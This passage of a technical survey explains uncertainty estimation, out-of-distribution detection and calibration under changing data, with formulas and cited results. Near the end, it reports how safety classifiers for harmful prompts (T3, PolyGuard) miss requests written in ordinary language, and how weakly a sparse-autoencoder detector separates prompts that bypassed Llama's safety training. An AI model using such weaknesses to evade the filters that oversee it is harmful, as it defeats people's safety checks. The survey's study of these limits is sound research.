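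### Dropout, Gaussian processes and epistemic neural networks

Monte Carlo dropout, the dropout method in the earlier comparisons, switches off random units during both training and prediction. Training covers many random subsets of the network, so these subsets should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. However, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the network sees more data, while the share of units switched off stays the same. Dropout's proponents presented it as approximate Bayesian inference, but later papers found that the approximation can be very poor.

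A Gaussian-process output layer instead bases its uncertainty on the distance between a new input's features and those of the training examples. Consider a single noise-free training example, a prior variance of 1, and a correlation of $\exp(-d^2/2)$ between outputs at distance $d$. The remaining variance at distance $d$ is

$$1 - \exp(-d^2),$$

which is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Doubt therefore grows with distance by construction.

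Distances between features are only as informative as the features themselves. If a network gives a foggy image almost the same features as a clear one, the output layer will still make a confident prediction. This may help explain the mixed results for Gaussian processes on cloudy satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues found that features from encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those from other encoders when the images were corrupted, even though they lost just as much information about the correct class.

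Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, describe ensembles, dropout and other methods in a single framework. An epistemic neural network receives an input $x$ and an index $z$ drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In an ensemble, the index selects a member. In dropout, it selects the units to switch off. The joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs is

$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \text{softmax}(f(x_t, z))_{y_t}.$$

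The outcomes are linked because the same index applies to all the inputs. Suppose a network predicts a 50% chance that a random person will see a drawing as a rabbit and a 50% chance that they will see it as a duck. If people are divided, the network should output 50% for every index. If it simply lacks data, it should output "rabbit" for half of the indices and "duck" for the rest. The joint predictions for two people's answers then match those for the fair coin in the first case and the trick coin in the second.

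The researchers' own design, the epinet, adds a small network to one that is already trained:

$$f(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{original network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{random and fixed}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for features from the original network. The fixed part makes the output vary with $z$. Training adjusts the learned part until the sum fits the labels for every likely $z$, which cancels most of the variation where there are data. Elsewhere, nothing forces the two parts to cancel.

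On ImageNet, the epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its marginal predictions were about as good as the original network's. The original network runs only once per input, so drawing many indices takes little extra compute. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages over 1,000 indices for each prediction.

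### What ordinary accuracy and calibration tests miss

The Neural Testbed tests joint predictions on artificial two-class problems, where the true probabilities are known. The loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Loss, one outcome | Loss, ten outcomes jointly |
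|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 7.8% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 7.9% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 8.0% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 8.5% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 8.2% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Ordinary ensembles and dropout were barely better than a single network, even on joint predictions. Adding prior functions, which are fixed random functions like the one in the epinet, reduced the ensemble's joint loss by a quarter without improving its marginal predictions. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples weights from an approximation of the posterior, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

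Osband and colleagues had agents use Thompson sampling to choose among 1,000 actions over 50,000 steps. An agent's regret was strongly correlated with its joint loss but not significantly correlated with its marginal loss. Wang, Sun and Grosse had earlier concluded that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice.

The testbed draws its test inputs from the same distribution as its training inputs, so these results concern doubt due to scarce data rather than to distribution shift. They don't contradict the finding that ensembles have an advantage on corrupted images, which researchers measured with marginal predictions.

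### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence can rise toward 100% as an input moves away from the data. The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each one.
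2. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region forever.
3. In that region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

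The result holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because dividing the logits by a constant only increases how far the input must move to reach the same confidence.

Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the images still received over 95% confidence.

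Other inputs, such as time, have no natural bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) found, on synthetic and real data, that predictions can reach the limit they approach far from the data just a few years beyond the observed time points.

Using several ReLU networks doesn't remove the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the uncertainty scores of ensembles and similar methods approach fixed values far from the training data. Suppose each of five networks becomes certain of its prediction. If all five choose the same class, the ensemble becomes certain too. If they split three to two, its confidence in the majority class stays at 60% no matter how much farther the input moves.

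### Fixing confidence far from the data

To make networks uncertain about noise, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalized confident predictions on them. They also searched near each noise image for the version that produced the most confidence, and applied the penalty there. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10, average confidence stayed at 76%. The network could still reach 99.9% confidence on noise that was scaled up enough, though the median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

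Changing the output layer can give a guarantee. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer only. For two classes, if the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged prediction is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \quad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

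Far from the data, both $m$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$ grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. Here is an example in which both equal $0.5\alpha$:

| Scale $\alpha$ | Single network | Single network, temperature 2 | Gaussian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 92% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 83% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 83% |

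Developers can add the Gaussian to a trained network without changing which class it ranks first. Increasing the prior variance of the weights lowers the limit on confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence near the data. The proof covers only two classes, although experiments with more classes gave similar results.

A limit of 83% may still be much too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then grows faster than $m$, so the prediction approaches 50%.

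Radial basis function networks also give uncertain predictions far from their training data. Each unit responds to the distance from one training example, and all the responses fade to zero as the distances grow, leaving the classes with equal probabilities. None of these guarantees ensures the right level of uncertainty at moderate distances, where many corrupted images lie.

### When Bayesian averaging does worse than one network

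Approximating the Bayesian average more closely can also make predictions worse. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines averages computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method for sampling weights from the posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average was over 5 points more accurate than a single network. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. On handwritten digits obscured by simulated fog, one Bayesian model did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

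The mechanism is easiest to see in the corners of the digit images, where the pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on these pixels have no effect on the training predictions, so their posterior distribution is the same as their prior, and every sampled network has random weights there. Ordinary training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pushes these weights to zero.

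Suppose fog raises 100 of these pixels from 0 to 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The pixels then add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each unit in the first layer. If a unit's input would otherwise be 0, ReLU removes the negative half of this noise, so the unit's average output across the sampled networks is 0.4 instead of 0. Averaging more networks does not remove this error, and it passes to later layers. In a model that is linear in its weights, the noise would cancel in the average.

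Black corners are an extreme case of a general problem, which arises whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant in the training data but changes when the model is used. Noise changes many of these sums, and it was among the most damaging corruptions in the tests.

This failure is the opposite of the one in the regression example, where the model family excluded the truth and the data made the model too certain. Here, the family contains networks that work well under the shift, but the posterior also includes many that do not, and nothing in the training data rules them out.

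Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network with the unused weights near zero, but they may ignore a new feature that matters. In the two-weight example, weight decay sets $w_2$ to zero in every member, so the members agree however large $x_2$ becomes. Their agreement is useful if $x_2$ measures fog but dangerous if it measures a symptom that no patient in the training data had. Without weight decay, the unused weights stay near their random starting values, and the members disagree.

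Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It improved accuracy on most corruptions and was competitive with ensembles on photographs from another dataset. However, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network when they changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, and the prior assumes that new directions in the input are mostly irrelevant. Miani's method keeps the variation in weights that the training data don't determine, but it derives its posterior for a network that is linear in its weights, where the random contributions cancel in the average.

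### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Recent critics argue that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. The uncertainty in a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring more features of each case can reduce uncertainty that collecting more cases with the same features would not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that a richer model can explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise.

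The distinction is still useful despite this criticism. A hospital can fix the set of measurements and ask whether data from more patients would improve its forecasts, or fix the number of patients and ask whether another measurement would. A model's "irreducible" uncertainty is the part that more patients would not reduce, though another measurement might.

A more serious objection is that the usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not measure separate things. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review experiments in which aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic estimates at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Epistemic estimates were about as good as aleatoric estimates at predicting disagreement between human labelers, which is supposed to be aleatoric. They conclude that no exact split is possible. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also cites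 doubts about whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models, but treats measuring epistemic uncertainty as a central challenge.

In the regression example with noise variance $s^2$, the predictive variance is $s^2 + s^2x^2/100$, so noisier outcomes also increase the epistemic term, $s^2x^2/100$. Interval widths don't add the way these variances do. At $x = 20$ with $s = 1$, the noise and epistemic standard deviations are 1 and 2, while the total standard deviation is about 2.2.

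In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the split too crude for language models and propose four sources of uncertainty: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities for each next word or word fragment, and the procedure that uses those probabilities to select one. Separating these sources helps a developer find out why a model's answers vary, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

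An agent deciding whether to gather information can avoid some of these disputes by using joint predictions. It needs to estimate how much one observation would change its other predictions, whatever the uncertainty is called. That estimate still depends on the model family. The straight-line model's 95% prediction interval at $x = 20$ extends about 4.4 on either side of its prediction, so an agent using that model would greatly underestimate how much a measurement there would reveal.

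## Novelty detection: recognising inputs unlike the training data

A model's own uncertainty does not reliably grow on unfamiliar inputs, so developers often add a novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. It scores how familiar each input looks and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Which inputs it should flag depends on what "unlike the training data" means.

### Unlike in what respect?

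*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cars from trucks in clear-weather photographs. A car in fog is a covariate shift because it looks different from the training images, but "car" is still the right answer. A dog photographed on a clear day is a semantic shift. Neither available answer is right, even though the light and contrast are familiar.

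A detector that measures contrast would flag the foggy car but miss the dog, while one that looks for the features of a known class should flag the dog but not the foggy car. If the classifier handles fog well, flagging the foggy car only interrupts a correct answer. Engineers also try to make a classifier's outputs insensitive to changes like fog, and the better they succeed, the less useful those outputs are for detecting it.

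A developer who cares more about predicting errors than detecting novelty needs a different detector. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on a network's internal features were better at detecting unfamiliar medical images, while scores based on its confidence were better at predicting its mistakes.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the confidence that earlier sections used:

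$$s(x) = \max_k \hat p(y = k \mid x).$$

Using low confidence to detect novel inputs assumes that a classifier is less sure of them than of familiar ones. The detector needs only this ranking, so it can work even when confidence on novel inputs is far too high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. But a randomly chosen real digit still received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

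Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 86.7%, and so do logits of 10, 8 and 6. The energy score keeps the difference:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

The energy is −4.1 for the first set of logits and −10.1 for the second. Inputs with lower energy count as more familiar, on the assumption that training produces larger logits for inputs like the training data.

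Other scores use the features $e(x)$ that a network computes just before its output layer. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance makes a given distance count for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, moving 5 units along the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while moving 5 units along the second adds only 0.25. The method assumes that each class forms an elliptical cloud of the same shape.

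A nearest-neighbor score drops that assumption. It uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training example,

$$s(x) = -\lVert e(x) - e_{(k)} \rVert,$$

but the developer has to store the training features. Both distance scores assume that the network places novel inputs far from familiar ones.

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, so a developer can use its log-likelihood, $s(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$, as the score. This assumes that novel inputs have low probability density under the model.

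The last approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. The developer collects a set of outliers and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them by minimizing

$$E_{\text{in}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x), y)\bigr] + \alpha\, E_{\text{out}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f(x'), u)\bigr],$$

where CE is the log loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The method assumes that later novel inputs will resemble the chosen outliers. A variant adds an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as novel but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

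### Ranking, false alarms and base rates

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that the detector assigns a higher novelty score to a random novel input than to a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

A second measure is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags as novel when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and measure the share of novel inputs that are also accepted. Both measures are called FPR@95, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

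A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95% must flag 25% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of novel ones. Reducing that 25% to 5% while catching as many novel inputs requires an AUROC of 99%.

Even that detector would be hard to use if novel inputs were rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 novel ones and also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct alarms is

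$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Share of inputs that are novel | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Whether it is acceptable for only 1.9% of alarms to be correct depends on how burdensome it is to respond to one.

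This problem is hard to see on benchmarks that contain many novel inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct across thresholds. On a test in which 73% of the images were novel, their baseline had an AUROC of 91% and a precision–recall area of 96%. On a test in which 4.5% of the news stories were on novel subjects, the AUROC was 92% but the precision–recall area was 56%.

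### Why generative models can prefer foreign images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can fail completely as a measure of familiarity, even though it seems the most direct one, since generative models estimate $p(x)$ itself. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

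Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10: the pixel values have about the same average but vary less. A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose training has taught a model that each pixel value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average log-likelihood of data with mean 0 and variance $v$ is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{v}{2}$$

per pixel. For the training data, $v = 1$ and the result is −1.42. For foreign images with $v = 0.25$, it is −1.04. The difference is small for one pixel but adds up to 1,152 over 3,072 of them. The failure is also one-sided, as the explanation predicts: a Glow model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10.

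Making an image grayer was enough to raise its likelihood. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, because every one assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. The mathematical analysis uses an approximation and covers only a restricted form of Glow, but the unrestricted form also assigned the house numbers higher likelihoods.

In the simplified model, the most likely image is uniform gray, with every pixel at 0, but the model would almost never generate it. The squared distance of a generated image from the gray image is nearly always within a few hundred of 3,072, so typical images form a thin shell around the most likely one. A typicality test therefore flags inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. It would easily catch the foreign images, whose squared distance is about 768.

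Li and colleagues object that typicality has several definitions, which can give different results, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary. They also argue that even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ would not be enough to detect novelty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{novel})/p(x)$, and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0 and novel ones a bell curve centered at 2, both with variance 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar inputs, but the ratio is about 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, so the point at 2 is far more likely to be novel.

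### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Scores based on a classifier can also fail because the classifier learns features that distinguish its own classes, and those may not distinguish a new class from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used it to detect dogs as a new class. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, so the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. No other score computed from the same features could have done much better.

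To measure how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a second classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. A developer could do this only by knowing the novel inputs in advance. On ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of classes absent from ImageNet, even this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, although it used features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

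Ordinary detectors did worse than this second classifier, partly because they use every feature. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them beforehand.

Confidence is also an imperfect measure of novelty, because it reflects doubt about which known class fits. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a classifier unsure of the label even though the image is familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Novel images can also produce high confidence. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. Ensemble disagreement has the same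 limitation, since it also reflects doubt between known classes and shrinks as familiar data accumulate.

One of their examples from language is less convincing. A model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither treated over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels. If the model labels those examples correctly, its confidence is a failure only if the detector is meant to notice a change of source.

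Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure of unfamiliar pictures, can create the opposite problem by making it worse at recognizing familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. In one set of tests, it improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

### Whether detection can be guaranteed

There are also theoretical reasons for caution. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs in several general settings. The simplest obstacle is overlap between the distributions of familiar and novel inputs. For the two bell curves centered at 0 and 2, even a detector built from the exact distributions could not exceed an AUROC of 92%, because some values are likely under both.

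Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. A finite sample always leaves gaps between the training examples, and without further assumptions, an input that falls in a gap could be either familiar or novel.

They also prove positive results under stronger assumptions. Suppose every novel input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then safely accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Such a detector is essentially a nearest-neighbor method with a known threshold. If the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any given error rate.

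That number can be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. In practice, detection therefore relies on features that compress familiar inputs into a much smaller region, so it again matters what those features leave out.

One defence of novelty detection is that the impossible cases may be uncommon. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed on benchmarks because real data are better behaved than the worst case. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. For example, a network that has learned to tell hundreds of animals apart is less likely to mistake a new animal for a cat.

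Better scores may also use information that older ones discard. *CORE* (2026) splits a classifier's feature vector into a part that determines its confidence and a part that the output layer does not use. The unused part also points in a characteristic direction for each familiar class, so the method scores the two parts separately and adds the results. It achieved an average AUROC of 84.9% over five combinations of model and dataset and ranked first in three of them. The approach can help if the unused part distinguishes dogs from cats, but not if the network never computed the difference. Li and colleagues had tested earlier combinations of confidence and features and found no consistent gain.

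Together, the replies support using detectors for kinds of novelty a developer can anticipate and test, but they give no way to estimate the detection rate for kinds nobody has thought of.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Some shifts are invisible in any single input. In the scanner example, a bright spot normally appears on 17% of images. If the share rises to 31%, no individual image looks strange, because images with and without spots were both common before. In a batch of 200 images, however, the expected number of spots rises from 34 to 62. Chance variation has a standard deviation of only about 5.3, so the difference is obvious. In general, for an expected share $p$ and an observed share $\hat p$ in a batch of $n$,

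$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}},$$

which grows with the square root of the batch size.

Images contain too many pixels to compare one by one, so a batch test first reduces each input to a few numbers. A common procedure has three steps:

1. Run a trained classifier on a familiar batch and a new batch, and record the probability it gives each class.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
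3. Divide the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of classes, since each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With 10 classes and a limit of 5%, each comparison may use 0.5%.

In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared this procedure with alternatives and found that summarizing the inputs with a trained classifier worked best across the shifts they tried. The test can still miss changes that do not affect the classifier's outputs, as a test of this kind did in Roschewitz and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.

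Batch tests are poor at finding rare novel inputs. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, a batch of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. In very large batches, even trivial changes become statistically significant. With 100,000 images, a rise in the share with spots from 17% to 17.5% is more than four standard deviations. A batch test also cannot show which inputs are responsible or whether the model's accuracy has fallen. Monitoring a continuous stream adds the problem of repeated testing, which is part of drift detection.

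### Novelty for language models

All these methods need a sample of familiar data. For a large language model, the training data are usually too vast to summarize, and developers often don't disclose them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that these models are trained in several stages, each with its own data. A coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the later training on instructions, so the model may have the knowledge it needs but fail to follow the request. Novelty must therefore be defined relative to a reference point, and three methods from 2026 use different ones.

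**Geometry.** One option is to infer the missing statistics from the model itself. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of the next token, a word or word fragment, as a classification. Let $z$ be the model's features at that step, $\hat c$ its top-ranked token, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ the output weights and bias for token $c$. The distance to the point where the model would prefer $c$ instead is at least

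$$\frac{\lvert (w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c} - b_c \rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}.$$

The method averages this distance over the most likely alternatives, divides by the distance between $z$ and the average training feature, and averages the result over the whole answer. The average training feature is unknown, so the researchers substitute the point where the model's logits are closest to equal, which they can calculate from the output weights. In a related score, this substitute gave an AUROC of 66.1%, compared with 62.8% for an average computed from a sample of questions.

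On three reasoning benchmarks and two models, the distance score had an AUROC of 69% to 78%, compared with 62% to 73% for perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the generated tokens. Computing the distance score added less than 1 millisecond per token. The AUROC here measures how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones. Because a model can also err on familiar questions, these results do not show that the distance score detects novelty. Its advantage over perplexity can also shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

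**Typicality.** A developer can also choose the reference data. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, collected about 40,000 safe prompts and treated any prompt unlike them as a possible threat. Their method, T3, converts each prompt into vectors with three text-embedding models and measures its position relative to its nearest neighbors in the safe set. T3 then fits a model to these measurements, using only safe prompts. The table gives the share of safe prompts that one version of T3 flagged when it caught 95% of harmful ones. PolyGuard is a model trained to recognize harmful text.

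| Source of harmful text | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 72.7% |

T3 did best on toxic posts, which differ from the safe instructions in style as well as harmfulness, so part of its success may come from recognizing a different kind of text. A harmful request in ordinary language can look typical of the safe instructions, which would explain the weaker results lower in the table. On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, this version flagged 25.2% of safe prompts, compared with 14.8% for the safety model LlamaGuard 3. Even with a false alarm rate of 2.0%, about 95% of alarms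 would be false if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

**Sparse autoencoders.** The third method looks for novelty in a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a small number of active features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that an unfamiliar input should need more features, or unusual ones, and still leave a larger error. For an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, their score is

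$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{s}\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \sum_i z_i \ln\bigl((1-p_i)/p_i\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $p_i$ is how often that feature is active in training, and dividing by $s$, the median error on training data, puts the two parts on a similar scale. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

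To make novelty unambiguous, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without typos, then added typos to some of the words. They compared the AUROC of their score with two older ones:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 81.5% | 99.9% |

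The new score's advantage was clearest on the subtler shift. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, is more indirect because the researchers did not have its full training data. Typos in 5% of the words of exam questions cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as typos increased. In a separate test, a detector based on the number of extra active features was only 67.8% accurate at telling prompts that had bypassed the model's safety training from prompts that had failed to. The autoencoder for this model was trained on chat conversations, so familiarity was measured against those conversations, which are only a stand-in for Llama's training data.

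## Nonstationarity: keeping uncertainty estimates valid as the world changes

Corrections for covariate shift compare the population a model was trained on with the one it is used on. When the data keep changing, the population in use is not fixed, so there is no single target to correct for. Last year's examples may not reflect this year's conditions, so adding older data can make the model's estimates worse. The labels needed to detect one change may arrive after the next has begun. Using the model can also change the data.

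Deploying a model can change $p(y \mid x)$ and make its probabilities wrong. For example, a spam filter might correctly give 1,000 messages a 2% chance of being spam, since 20 of them are spam. Spammers then rewrite 180 blocked messages until these also score 2%. Now 200 of the 1,180 messages with that score are spam, or about 17%, even though the filter's parameters haven't changed. Retraining would help only until the spammers adapted again.

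No model of the data can account for every such change in advance, so statisticians have asked what a forecaster can guarantee without any assumptions about the data, as long as the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

### Why Bayesian forecasters expect to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution over all possible sequences of weather and updates it every day. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This applies to all the days with a forecast near 30%, or to any other set of days chosen using only the information available the day before. If the set is infinite, the forecaster's own distribution gives a probability of 100% that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero. This is because,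 under that distribution, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero each day, whatever happened before, so the differences average out over time.

Dawid considered this result destructive for the Bayesian theory of rational belief. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. The forecaster's distribution gave each temperature an independent 50% chance of exceeding its median, so the forecaster must treat the outcome as almost impossible luck, not as a reason to raise the next median. Any sensible forecaster would correct the medians, but doing so would contradict the original distribution. The forecaster's certainty of being calibrated is justified if the prior covers a family of models that includes the true process, but it may be mistaken under misspecification.

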